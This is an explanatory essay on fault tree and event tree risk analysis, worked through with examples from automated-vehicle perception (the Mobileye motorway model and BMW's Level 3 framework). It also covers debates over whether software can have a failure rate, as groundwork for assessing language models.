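# Placing general-purpose AI in risk trees: what automotive perception fault trees can teach

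## Fault trees and learned components

Fault tree analysis is a method for finding which combinations of failures in a system can cause a specified harm, and for estimating how probable that harm is. Engineers first used it in 1961 to study a missile launch control system, according to *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025). NASA was slow to adopt the method because an early calculation for the Apollo programme, which gave an unacceptably low chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back, put the agency off quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002). The nuclear industry meanwhile made fault trees routine. Developers of automated vehicles now apply them to cars in which neural networks interpret the camera images, and some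 researchers want to do something similar for large language models.

### How a fault tree works

The analyst works backwards from a harm, which engineers call the top event, such as a tank rupturing or a car hitting a pedestrian. Below it the analyst draws the events that could directly cause it, then the causes of those events, and so on down to the basic events, which are given a probability and not broken down further. Where to stop is a practical matter. *Fault tree*, a glossary entry from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, places the stopping point at the level where failure-rate data exist for the part or the operator's action.

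Every event in the tree either happens or does not, so the tree cannot represent partial failure. It includes only faults that lead to this one top event and that the analyst thought realistic, so it is not a complete list of what can go wrong.

Gates join the events. The event above an OR gate occurs if any of the events below it occurs, and the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. For two events A and B the arithmetic is:

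- OR: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)
- AND: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If A and B are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one doesn't change the probability of the other, the analyst can multiply their probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate, most analysts add the probabilities, which slightly overstates the risk. Stamatelatos and colleagues accept this approximation as accurate when the probabilities are below about 0.1.

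Jahanian works through a small tree for an industrial safety function that has to detect a hazard and then operate a valve to contain it. Either of two detection paths is enough to detect the hazard, and either of two valves is enough to contain it. The first path has two sensors and a logic unit and fails if any of the three fails. The second has one sensor and a relay and fails if either does. The probability of being out of action when needed is 0.000876 for each sensor, 0.00056 for the logic unit, about 0.0000005 for the relay and 0.00655 for each valve. The gate-by-gate calculation is as follows.

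| Event | Gate | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detection path fails | OR | 0.000876 + 0.000876 + 0.00056 | 0.00231 |
| Second detection path fails | OR | 0.000876 + 0.0000005 | 0.000876 |
| Both detection paths fail | AND | 0.00231 × 0.000876 | 0.0000020 |
| Both valves fail | AND | 0.00655 × 0.00655 | 0.0000429 |
| Safety function fails (top event) | OR | 0.0000020 + 0.0000429 | 0.000045 |

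The same tree can be rewritten as a list of minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. This tree has seven, of which six pair one of the three parts in the first path with one of the two in the second, and the two valves make the seventh. The valve pair accounts for about 95% of the top event's probability, so better sensors would barely reduce it. Stamatelatos and colleagues report a similar concentration in many past analyses, where fewer than a fifth of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the top event's probability.

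The valve pair also shows how much the calculated probability depends on assuming that failures are independent. The two valves are identical, and a cut set made of identical parts is a warning sign, because a single manufacturing defect could disable both. In the extreme case where one valve never fails without the other, the probability of losing both is 0.00655 instead of 0.0000429, and the top event becomes roughly 150 times as likely, even though the fault tree diagram is unchanged. Multiplying probabilities also easily produces very small numbers. The NASA handbook calls a top-event probability of one in a billion or lower "fictitious" and says it generally means that the analyst has overlooked a more likely route to the harm.

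### Event trees, rates and demands

An event tree runs in the other direction. It begins with an initiating event, such as a burst pipe in a power plant, and branches on whether each system that should respond succeeds or fails. In the NRC's *Event tree*, each sequence of branches ends in either safe recovery or damage to the reactor core. For a car, the initiating event might be a pedestrian stepping into the lane. The tree would branch first on whether the perception system detects the pedestrian in time, then on whether the brakes respond, and one end state would be a collision.

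The probability at each branch is conditional on everything before it. The rule behind this is the AND-gate formula above, which Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls essential to every computation of this kind because it ensures that the analyst accounts for dependencies. Analysts generally use the two kinds of tree together. The event tree lays out the sequence, and a fault tree supplies the probability for any branch that depends on whether a complicated system fails. "Risk tree" is a convenient name for any model in this family.

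The numbers in a risk tree can have different units, and mixing them up can easily make the result meaningless. A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, usually per hour. For a part with a constant failure rate λ, the probability of a failure within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. A failure rate suits a pump that runs all day. A relief valve sits idle until the pressure rises, so the useful figure is the probability that it sticks when it has to open. Engineers call each such occasion a demand, and the figure a probability of failure per demand.

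Getting from one to the other takes a third number, the demand rate:

hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure per demand

Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) apply this to a gas flare system in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*. In their example, a second safeguard backs up the safety function, and by their figures the function may fail when needed about once in a hundred years. That allows at most 5 failures per 1,000 demands if there are two demands a year, and at most 5 per 10,000 if there are twenty. The tolerated harm is the same in both cases, but the function has to be ten times as reliable on each demand.

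Even in established industries, the choice of unit is not always settled. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety functions, recommends a probability per demand for functions needed no more than once a year and a rate per hour for functions that work continuously. For functions needed more than once a year it permits either, and Lundteigen and colleagues criticize it for giving no guidance on which to choose. A car's perception system is needed far more often than that, since in traffic it may face many pedestrians in an hour.

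### A component that learns from examples

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) says that most automated vehicles work on the same principle of perceiving, planning and acting. (MTBF is the mean time between failures, the inverse of a failure rate.) Perception software turns sensor readings into a digital model of the surroundings, planning software picks a manoeuvre, and the steering and brakes carry it out.

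The perception software usually includes a trained classifier, a neural network whose internal numbers engineers adjust until its outputs mostly match the labels on a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the rule it uses to tell pedestrians from lamp posts, and no amount of training so far has made it perfect.

A perception system can make two basic kinds of error. In a false negative, it fails to report something that is there, such as a pedestrian, and the car may not brake. In a false positive, it reports an object that is not there, and the car may brake hard with another car close behind. Engineers can usually trade one kind of error for the other by changing how much evidence the system needs before it reports an object.

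Errors like these can serve as inputs to a fault tree. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which presents a method for analysing AI-enabled driving automation, gives an example with hazardous braking as the top event. The tree divides this event into three cases: the tracking software misses an object, the system underestimates speed, or both happen at once. These cases are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add. Speed error varies by degree, but an event in a fault tree either occurs or doesn't, so the method counts a speed error as an event only when it exceeds a set threshold.

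The probability an analyst should enter for a miss depends on the scene being classified. A network that rarely misses a pedestrian in daylight may do much worse at night in heavy rain. For hardware, the NASA handbook likewise calls for a failure rate that fits both the particular application of a part and the environment in which it operates. For automated vehicles, the limits of that environment are set by the operational design domain, the stated set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. The domain of BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which allows the driver to look away from the road, is traffic jams on motorways at up to 60 km/h, where there are no oncoming cyclists and few pedestrians to account for.

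### What the car standards ask for

Three international standards each cover part of the safety of such a car, but none gives a method for deriving a tolerable number of missed detections from a tolerable number of collisions.

The oldest of these standards is ISO 26262, on functional safety. It deals with malfunctions, meaning departures from the system's specified behaviour. Its numerical failure-rate targets apply to random hardware faults, such as a memory cell that flips. A summary by the chip maker Texas Instruments (2020) gives the limit as 10 failures per billion hours for the strictest safety class and 100 for the two classes below it. The calculation leaves out systematic failures, which have a fixed cause in the design and recur whenever the triggering conditions do. Oboril and colleagues illustrate the difference with a perception system that could miss an object either because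 radiation flipped a bit or because its neural network was poorly trained. The car behaves identically in both cases, but only the flipped bit counts towards the target.

ISO 26262 also takes the specification as given. If the specification doesn't say that the car should slow for potholes, hitting one at speed is not a malfunction. That example comes from *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the safety framework behind the BMW system. Their larger objection is that, under the standard, engineers are supposed to fix every error they find, which cannot work for perception. If a system must detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre, enough testing will always turn up a case where it fails. The next edition seems unlikely to change what the standard covers, since the draft that ISO put to a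 twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026 still excludes the "nominal performance" of the electronics from its scope.

ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers much of what this leaves out. It deals with hazardous behaviour that occurs without a fault, when the system's perception or decision-making is not good enough for the situation. For cars that drive without constant supervision, the standard suggests starting from an acceptable level of risk for the whole vehicle and breaking it down into performance figures for the components, but Werling and colleagues find it vague on how to do so.

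The gap matters less while a driver is watching. For a lane-keeping aid, engineers can cap the steering force so that the car never swerves violently, and leave the driver to correct a gentle drift. One failure to keep the lane every 1,000 hours might then be acceptable, and a manufacturer can demonstrate a rate like that on the road. If the driver isn't watching, the components have to provide nearly all of the safety.

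ISO/PAS 8800, the newest of the three, deals with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. ISO lists its subjects as including the derivation of suitable safety requirements, data quality and testing. Werling and colleagues argue that the derivation starts too late, with the vehicle-level target already broken down into error rates and one of them assigned to the AI component. They are not neutral, since they propose their own framework to fill this gap. But the gap is real, and a risk tree can fill it by breaking down the target and assigning the error rates.

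### General-purpose models

A large language model is also a trained neural network. Its developer first trains it to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, then trains it further to respond usefully to requests. A pedestrian classifier takes in images from a car's cameras and returns one of a few labels, whereas a language model can take in and return almost any text, so the same model may summarise a patient's notes and write accounting software. It is general-purpose in the sense that people can use it for many tasks its developer has not listed in advance. An agent is a system in which a language model takes a series of actions through tools to complete a task. It might run a command, read the result, edit a file and send an email, with each step depending on the ones before.

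In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) doubt that the established methods can be applied to AI unchanged. They argue that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify and bound the ways a system fails, but that this does not hold for the most advanced AI systems, which have general-purpose capabilities and operate in open-ended environments. The paper grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, and this claim rests more on considered judgement than on measurement.

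To assign a number to a basic event in a fault tree, an analyst needs a failure that can meaningfully be expressed as a rate, a known mix of inputs, an agreed way to judge an output wrong, a unit of exposure, tests that resemble real use, and some idea of which failures tend to occur together. Perception classifiers meet these conditions imperfectly, but engineers still include them in fault trees. Which of these conditions do language models and agents meet, and what can an analyst put in the tree for the conditions they don't meet?

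## How a rate of missed objects becomes a rate of collisions

Most perception errors harm nobody. If the software misses a car that is pulling away, or a van parked well off the road, the vehicle drives on as it would have anyway. To turn a rate of missed objects into a rate of collisions, an analyst also has to know how often a miss happens in a situation where it does damage. Oboril and colleagues, who work at Intel and Mobileye, calculate this for motorway driving from public data. Their paper contains several slips, but it gives enough of the inputs for a reader to recompute the main figures.

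### Relevant errors and dangerous situations

One way to sort perception errors is by whether the system overestimates or underestimates the danger. It overestimates the danger when it reports a phantom object, or reports a car as closer or slower than it is. It underestimates the danger when it misses an object, or reports a car as farther away or faster than it is.

An error of either kind is safety-relevant if and only if it changes the safety decision of the planning software, so that the car makes an emergency manoeuvre it doesn't need or fails to make one it does. It is also severe if the resulting collision could cause serious or fatal injuries. When one car follows another, this definition gives a simple test for underestimates. The error counts if

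perceived distance > safe distance > real distance

Suppose the safe distance is 60 metres and the car ahead is 50 metres away. Reporting it at 70 metres is a relevant error because the planner will treat the gap as safe when it isn't, but reporting it at 55 metres is not, because the planner will still slow down. Missing the car altogether is, in effect, reporting it at an infinite distance. The safe distance comes from a set of formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It depends on the speeds of both cars, the rear car's response time, how much the rear car might accelerate before it responds, and how hard the front car could reasonably brake (Weast, 2020, *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*).

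A situation is potentially dangerous if a perception error would cause a collision. For a missed object, an example is a stationary car ahead. For a phantom object, an example is a car following so closely that its driver can't react in time when the automated car brakes for nothing.

A collision needs both the error and the situation. Oboril and colleagues treat the two as independent and multiply them, separately for each range of speeds:

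collision rate = sum over speed ranges of (share of driving time × error rate × probability of a dangerous situation)

The error rate is in errors per hour and the other two quantities are plain fractions, so the result is in collisions per hour.

Their motorway example leaves out collisions caused by planning errors and phantom objects. They argue that formal driving rules can keep the planner safe as long as perception is correct. They exclude phantoms because, in their data, a phantom would have to keep the car braking hard for more than a second to have noticeable consequences, and a one-second phantom at 130 km/h would cause a severe collision only if the car behind were less than 20 metres away.

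### How often motorway traffic is dangerous

The probabilities of dangerous situations come from HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports 16.5 hours of measurements at six sites, covering 110,000 vehicles and 45,000 km of driving, though Oboril and colleagues give the length as 150 hours. A moment counts as dangerous if the car ahead is braking, or if it is accelerating or holding its speed but the car behind could reach it in under five seconds.

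| Speed range | Share of driving time | Probability of a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
| 100–130 km/h | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| 130–180 km/h | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| All | 1.000 | | 0.199 |

The weighted total is 0.199, so about one severe miss in five would lead to a collision. The paper gives the total as 0.176 at one point, but that figure is for the middle speed range alone, and the results that follow use 0.199. The 100–130 km/h range accounts for 57% of the total and the slowest range for 36%. Danger is most frequent in the slowest range, which the paper calls the key contributor to collisions, but cars spend far more time at 100–130 km/h.

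An analyst can also start from a target collision rate and use the same formula to calculate how often the perception system may miss objects. To keep severe collisions to one per million hours, the system may make at most 0.000005 severe misses per hour, or one every 200,000 hours. This calculation assumes that the detector misses objects equally often at every speed. The paper defends this assumption as reasonable as long as the sensor can see farther than the safe distance, but notes that distant objects are harder to detect and matter more at high speed.

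They set the target at 10 to 100 times better than human drivers. For German motorways they take 19,980 accidents in 2019 and 252.8 billion kilometres driven, assume an average of 100 km/h, and get one accident per 130,000 hours. They describe these accidents as severe or fatal, but Destatis, Germany's federal statistical office, lists 19,976 motorway accidents with an injury of any severity in *Verkehrsunfälle* (2020). In those accidents, 356 people died and 5,835 were seriously hurt. Even if each of those people had been in a separate accident, there would have been only about one severe accident per 400,000 hours, and a perception system would have to be three times as reliable as their figure suggests to match human drivers. Weast's figure for human drivers, which isn't specific to motorways, is one injury accident per 50,000 hours. The human benchmark therefore varies about eightfold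 depending on which roads and injuries are counted.

### Seventeen frames or three misses

To estimate a collision rate from perception errors, Oboril and colleagues needed recordings to test a detector on. They found no public set of motorway recordings that was large enough, so they used a set from the ride-hailing company Lyft, with 25,200 frames covering 1.4 hours. The detector, PointPillars, is a neural network that finds objects in the output of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Because the recordings lacked detailed speed data for other vehicles, they made the worst-case assumption that every vehicle ahead was stationary and the automated car was driving at the speed limit.

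PointPillars made three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total. Seventeen frames in 5,040 seconds is 12.1 per hour, although the paper prints "12.1 errors/second". The collision rate follows directly:

12.1 × 0.199 = 2.4 severe collisions per hour

That is about one collision every 0.4 hours, against one every 130,000 hours for human drivers. The paper uses PointPillars only to demonstrate the method, so the result is not a finding about automated cars. PointPillars on its own finds around 90% of objects, and a production vehicle would combine several kinds of sensor.

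Their calculation counts every frame as a new situation. The three misses lasted a little over a second each on average, so each one was counted five or six times. Counting misses instead of frames gives 3 ÷ 1.4 = 2.1 misses per hour, and one severe collision every 2.3 hours. This changes the result almost sixfold, even though the detector and the recordings are the same.

Neither count is quite right. The number of missed frames depends on the sensor's frame rate. At twice the frame rate, the detector would have missed about 34 frames and the calculated collision rate would have doubled, even though the misses would still have lasted 3.4 seconds. Counting frames also allows one short miss to cause several collisions. Counting misses underestimates the rate, because it gives each miss only one chance to coincide with danger, and the car ahead might start braking halfway through a miss. On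 the model's other assumptions, the answer lies between 0.4 and 2.3 hours.

Weast raises the same problem by asking whether a sensor that identifies an object in 59 frames out of 60 has failed. He answers that a failure matters only if it affects the car's ability to follow its safety rules. That seems right, but applying it requires a figure for how long a miss must last before the car responds too late. Oboril and colleagues consider duration when they set phantom objects aside, but they leave the duration of misses to future work.

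Other weaknesses in the inputs affect the result too:

- With only three misses, chance alone leaves a wide range. A 95% confidence interval runs from one severe collision every 0.8 hours to one every 11.
- The errors come from one kind of driving and the dangerous situations from another. The HighD drivers were also human, and an automated car that kept longer distances would get into fewer of these situations.
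- HighD is too small for its purpose. The authors found that the distribution of speeds changed considerably with every additional file they analysed.
- The two factors overlap. A miss counts as relevant only if the object was within the safe distance, so the error rate already reflects, in part, how often something was dangerously close. Multiplying by 0.199 discounts for this again, which could make the collision rate look up to five times too low. The assumption that every vehicle ahead was stationary pushes the other way.

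None of this changes the conclusion for PointPillars, which falls short of human drivers by a factor of tens of thousands on any of these counts. But a factor of five or six could decide whether a system close to its target passes.

### BMW's risk target

Werling and colleagues' framework underpinned the approval of BMW's traffic-jam system, Personal Pilot L3, which BMW introduced in 2024 and has since stopped offering on its flagship saloon. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that the company cited weak demand when it left the system off the revised 7 Series, and that development continues. *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (electrive, 2026) adds that such systems are expensive and work in only a few situations. Neither article gives safety as a reason.

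The framework begins with a risk target, which the authors express in injuries rather than collisions. For each of three levels of injury (light or worse, severe or worse, and fatal), the system has to satisfy:

k × injury rate with the system driving < injury rate with a human driving

The factor k is greater than 1 and provides a safety margin. Crashes that other road users cause and that the system could not have prevented do not count against the system. In the paper's example, people driving in the same conditions suffer 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, or 0.00000015 severe or worse injuries per hour. The comparison has to use the same conditions because human drivers are safer in some conditions than in others. Restricting a system to easier roads reduces its risk, but it can also make the target stricter.

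All the figures in these examples are illustrative. The authors say they gave up some realism to explain the method, so the figures are not evidence of how safe the BMW system was.

### Two formulas for two kinds of exposure

Engineers then divide the target among hazard scenarios, such as a car cutting in or an obstacle in the lane. For each one, they use one of two formulas, depending on how the scenario exposes the system to failure.

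For a short-lived demand, such as a slower car suddenly pulling in ahead:

injury rate = scenarios per hour × probability of the wrong response × probability of a collision × probability of an injury

For continuous operation, such as following a truck:

injury rate = share of driving time in the scenario × wrong actions per hour × probability of a collision × probability of an injury

The first adds two factors to the hazard-rate formula for safety functions, the probabilities of a collision and of an injury. The second uses driving time in place of demands. Oboril and colleagues use the continuous form in their motorway formula, which multiplies a share of driving time by errors per hour. This is why they have trouble with the duration of a miss. If each approach to a slower car were a demand, a miss would count once, when it made the approaching car brake too late.

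BMW's main worked example is a partly blocked lane. The car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped between two lanes, and the automated car suddenly has an obstacle in front of it. Fleet data in the example suggest that this happens once every 50 hours. The engineers assume that a collision is certain if the car doesn't respond and that one collision in ten is fatal, and they allow the scenario one death per billion hours. The highest acceptable probability of the wrong response is then:

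0.000000001 ÷ (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 0.0000005

The car is allowed to fail in one encounter out of two million. Showing this by direct testing would take about two million encounters without a failure, or 100 million hours of driving at one encounter every 50 hours. BMW instead has three sensors vote on whether to brake, so engineers can test each sensor to a much less demanding standard.

When a test produces no failures, the engineers don't enter a zero. They estimate the probability of failure per demand as

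(failures + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

The estimated failure probability is the average of all possible values, weighted by how well each fits the test results, assuming all were equally plausible before testing. A sensor that detects the obstacle in all of 1,000 re-enactments on a test track gets a failure probability of 1 in 1,002. (One of the paper's examples gives a figure ten times lower, evidently by mistake.) For continuous operation, the estimate is (failures + 1) ÷ hours, so 2,000 hours of driving without losing the lane gives 0.0005 failures per hour. The estimate is cautious, and it stays well above zero until the engineers have a lot of data.

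### Simulation in place of a fault tree

Werling and colleagues use fault trees and event trees early in development to get a first indication of the risk and of how much data they will need. They find the trees too crude for the final estimate, mainly because the events in them are all-or-nothing.

A car travelling at 60 km/h and slowing at 7 metres per second squared, the rate in BMW's example, needs just under 20 metres to stop. If it starts braking 15 metres from an obstacle, it hits the obstacle at about 30 km/h. If it never brakes, it hits the obstacle at 60 km/h. A fault tree with a threshold at 20 metres would count both collisions as the same failure, although the injuries would be very different. An analyst can add branches for more cases, but detection distance, speed and the position of the obstacle all vary continuously and affect one another.

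The framework therefore uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link each variable to the ones it directly affects, and each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables affecting it. To decide which conditions to include, the engineers run track experiments that vary several at once. They illustrate the advantage with artificial data in which four conditions might affect how far away a sensor detects the obstacle. Ninety-six runs covering every combination showed that the angle of the stopped vehicle mattered and that its effect depended on the car's speed, whereas a hundred runs that changed one condition at a time did not show that the angle mattered.

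A computer then draws values from the network at random, many times over. For the blocked lane, each draw works as follows:

1. It selects a type of obstacle, a car 72% of the time and a truck otherwise, and then its position and angle and the speed of the automated car. These distributions come from fleet data and keep the correlations between variables, such as the tendency of a vehicle that intrudes further into the lane to have a larger offset as well.
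2. It selects the distance at which each sensor detects the obstacle, given those conditions.
3. Equations of motion give the point at which the car starts to brake and its speed on impact, if it hits anything.
4. A model based on accident records converts the impact speed and the masses of the vehicles into a probability of injury.

In the example, 100,000 draws give an average probability of severe or fatal injury of 0.000056 per encounter, with a margin of error of about a fifth. Multiplying by 0.02 encounters per hour gives 0.0000011 such injuries per hour. The rate for this one scenario is more than seven times the target for the whole system.

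The simulation also shows that most of the risk comes from encounters at higher speed, where the sensors detect the obstacle later and the car needs more room to stop. More accurate braking would hardly help. Lowering the system's top speed would reduce the risk, but drivers could then use the system much less often. The engineers instead limit how much faster the car may travel than the traffic beside it, because the fleet data show that vehicles tend to stop between lanes when traffic in the next lane is jammed.

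*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, by Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), compares a fault tree with a Bayesian network for the same two-sensor perception system. The data are again invented. Removing heavy traffic as a cause of error reduces the probability of a missed object to zero in the fault tree, but only by a factor of about 3.6 in the network. The results differ partly because the network accounts for heavy traffic hiding objects from view, and partly because it allows for occasional sensor failures from causes outside the model. An engineer relying on the fault tree would therefore greatly overestimate the benefit of a fix for heavy traffic.

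A simulation still depends on its input distributions, and data from one setting may be of little use in another. HighD would not have suited BMW's system. According to *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), it consists mainly of faster traffic, while the UN regulation for automated lane keeping at the time covered speeds up to 60 km/h. Werling and colleagues also accept that they may have overlooked some scenarios and that traffic may change, possibly because of automated cars themselves. BMW therefore monitors the cars it has sold and can switch the system off on particular stretches of road if incidents cluster there. Werling and colleagues report that the system is performing within expected norms but give no figures.

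### What these calculations relied on

An analyst who wanted to do the same for a language model or an agent would need an equivalent of each of these:

- failure rate: past failures per hour or per encounter, taken as a guide to future ones
- mix of inputs: traffic recordings and fleet data
- errors that matter: those that change the planner's safety decision
- ground truth: the real distance to the car ahead
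- unit of exposure: hours, frames or encounters
- tests: recorded drives and track re-enactments, assumed to resemble use
- independence: assumed in the motorway calculation, replaced by a model of the dependencies in BMW's

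## Whether software can have a failure rate

PointPillars missed three objects in 1.4 hours of recorded driving, and the motorway calculation turned those misses into a rate. But nothing in the network wore out or broke, and it would miss the same three objects if given the same recording again. It isn't obvious that the network has a failure rate in the sense that a valve does.

### The argument from random inputs

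The usual case for giving software a failure rate runs as follows:

1. A program that nobody changes fails on a fixed set of inputs and succeeds on all the others.
2. In use, inputs reach the program at random, from a distribution that stays the same.
3. So on each demand there is a definite probability, p, that the input belongs to the set on which the program fails.

Suppose a pedestrian detector always fails on people carrying umbrellas at night, never fails on anyone else, and one encounter in 5,000 is with such a person. Then its failure probability p is 0.0002 per demand, even though its response to any image is completely predictable.

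Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, accept that software considered alone is either correct or incorrect. They derive a failure rate by also considering the environment that supplies its inputs. If successive inputs are independent and each causes a failure with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At ten encounters an hour, the umbrella detector would fail about once every 500 hours.

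### Khlaaf's objection

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that fault trees and other techniques from hardware safety do not suit AI. Engineers developed them for parts that fail at random and at measurable rates. Software failures are systematic, meaning that design flaws cause them. Khlaaf gives the example of a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same time. Only a design change removes it. Khlaaf argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does little to uncover design flaws.

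Littlewood (2000) had already answered the claim about randomness in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. "Systematic" means only that a failure recurs when its circumstances do, and in use nobody knows when those circumstances will next arise. This reply applies well to race conditions, because whether one causes a failure can depend on what else the computer is doing at that moment. Littlewood thinks such failures only strengthen the case for using probabilities.

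This reply rebuts the idea that a systematic failure can't have a probability, but it doesn't address Khlaaf's other point. An engineer who knows only that p is 0.0002 still doesn't know that umbrellas cause the failures.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about words. On a system-safety mailing list, the critic Nick Tudor wrote that the environment is random, not the software, and Littlewood (2015) replied "Exactly" in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*. The thread also includes the claim that the software itself therefore has no reliability. Both sides could accept that p depends on both the program and how it is used. The umbrella detector, for example, would have a higher p in a rainier city without any change to its code.

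The NASA handbook's rule that a failure rate must fit the environment therefore applies to software as well as hardware. Littlewood points out that an operating system's reliability can differ greatly from one site to another, and that there was no way to predict a program's reliability under one pattern of use from tests under another.

### When the premises fail

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, use examples to dispute the premises. One is a program that adds 1 to a counter each time it runs. The counter can go no higher than 65,535, so the program succeeds 65,535 times in a row, and on the next run the counter returns to zero and the output is wrong. Its failures don't depend on a fixed set of inputs unless "input" includes everything the program has stored from earlier runs.

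Another example concerns the distribution of inputs. A program that mishandles 29 February starts running on 1 March 2016. It runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, until the end of 28 February 2020, and fails the next day.

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples do not meet the conditions for using a Bernoulli process, which is a series of independent trials with the same probability of failure each time. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the leap-year case a textbook mistake because the test should have sampled all the dates on which the program would run. They add that in 1997 they published guidance on software with stored state.

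They are logically right, but their reply is less reassuring in practice. In both examples the record was perfect until the failure, and the tester would have had to know about the counter or the calendar beforehand to see that the sample was bad.

Demands may also not be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) note that analysts often assume independence and that it is mathematically convenient. For a car's perception system, whether demands are independent depends on what counts as one. PointPillars' 17 missed frames came in three runs, so it was much more likely to miss a frame if it had missed the one before. Encounters with different vehicles are closer to independent.

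The premises are most plausible for systems such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system. Littlewood and Strigini argue that demands on such a system may come a year apart, so the outcome of one should not affect the next, and that there are good reasons to expect p to stay roughly constant for some time. The software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had a target of at most one failure per 1,000 demands, and engineers eventually used statistical testing to show that it met this target. Supporting that claim with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 representative demands without a failure.

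### Rates too low to test

For civil aircraft, the target is often fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and that an aircraft has many critical systems.

Nobody can demonstrate such a rate by testing alone. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure every 10 billion hours on average. A tester running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would be 114 years, and one failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

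A long record without failures helps less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper shows that, for an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate,

probability of surviving another t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the number of hours already run without failure. After 1,000 good hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first see a billion. Someone who starts out confident in the software needs less testing, but then most of the conclusion comes from the initial confidence. In one of their examples, an observer who wants an even chance of a million hours after testing for only a thousand essentially has to believe it before the test begins.

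Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli use data from an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood cites a study of large IBM systems that helps explain why, in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would show up only once in about 5,000 years. Testers almost never encounter such a fault, and removing one barely improves reliability, but a system can contain a great many of them.

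These results rule out only very low rates. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini say they never set a fixed numerical limit, and that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Butler and Finelli's figures show how much it can vary. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can run one every tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years shrink to 16 days.

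Cheap computing has made testing on that scale more practical since then, but someone still has to judge whether each output is correct. Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes much longer than running the program. By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini thought that doubts about the test set-up, including its means of judging outputs, could matter more than the number of tests. Judging outputs seems likely to be the main constraint for language models too. A service that handles a million requests a day receives 30,000 in about 43 minutes. If none fails, that is enough to support a claim of no more than one failure in 10,000, but checking all 30,000 answers would probably take much longer than collecting them.

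### Why BMW gives probabilities to some software failures only

Werling and colleagues' framework assigns many probabilities to software, but they say there are "no broadly accepted methods" for validating software reliability statistically. They therefore handle bugs through development rules, such as automated code analysis and tests that run every line. They use probabilities only for shortfalls in performance, such as a sensor that detects an obstacle too late.

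The argument from random inputs applies equally to programming errors and misclassified images. Either can make a car brake unnecessarily when an input triggers a fixed flaw. The reason for treating them differently is practical. Perception networks make so many mistakes that engineers can't fix them all but can count them on a test track. Engineers fix ordinary bugs when they find them, so the remaining bugs are the ones nobody has seen.

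BMW's simulated injury rate leaves out bugs. Werling and colleagues instead rely on experience that the development rules make bugs rare enough. Aviation takes a similar approach. Its software standard, DO-178C, states that following its procedures does not justify assigning the software a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor defend this approach by citing nearly 30 years of good service. Littlewood and Strigini replied in 2022 that this defense is itself a statistical argument, but one that nobody has worked out properly.

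A language model's wrong answers resemble missed pedestrians much more than ordinary bugs, because they are common enough to count and the model's developer can't remove them one by one. Under BMW's division, they belong with the failures that are assigned a probability.

### One prompt a thousand times, or a thousand prompts once

Language models add a complication because the same prompt can produce different answers. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Khlaaf counts this kind of non-deterministic behaviour as a further reason why hardware techniques don't apply to machine learning.

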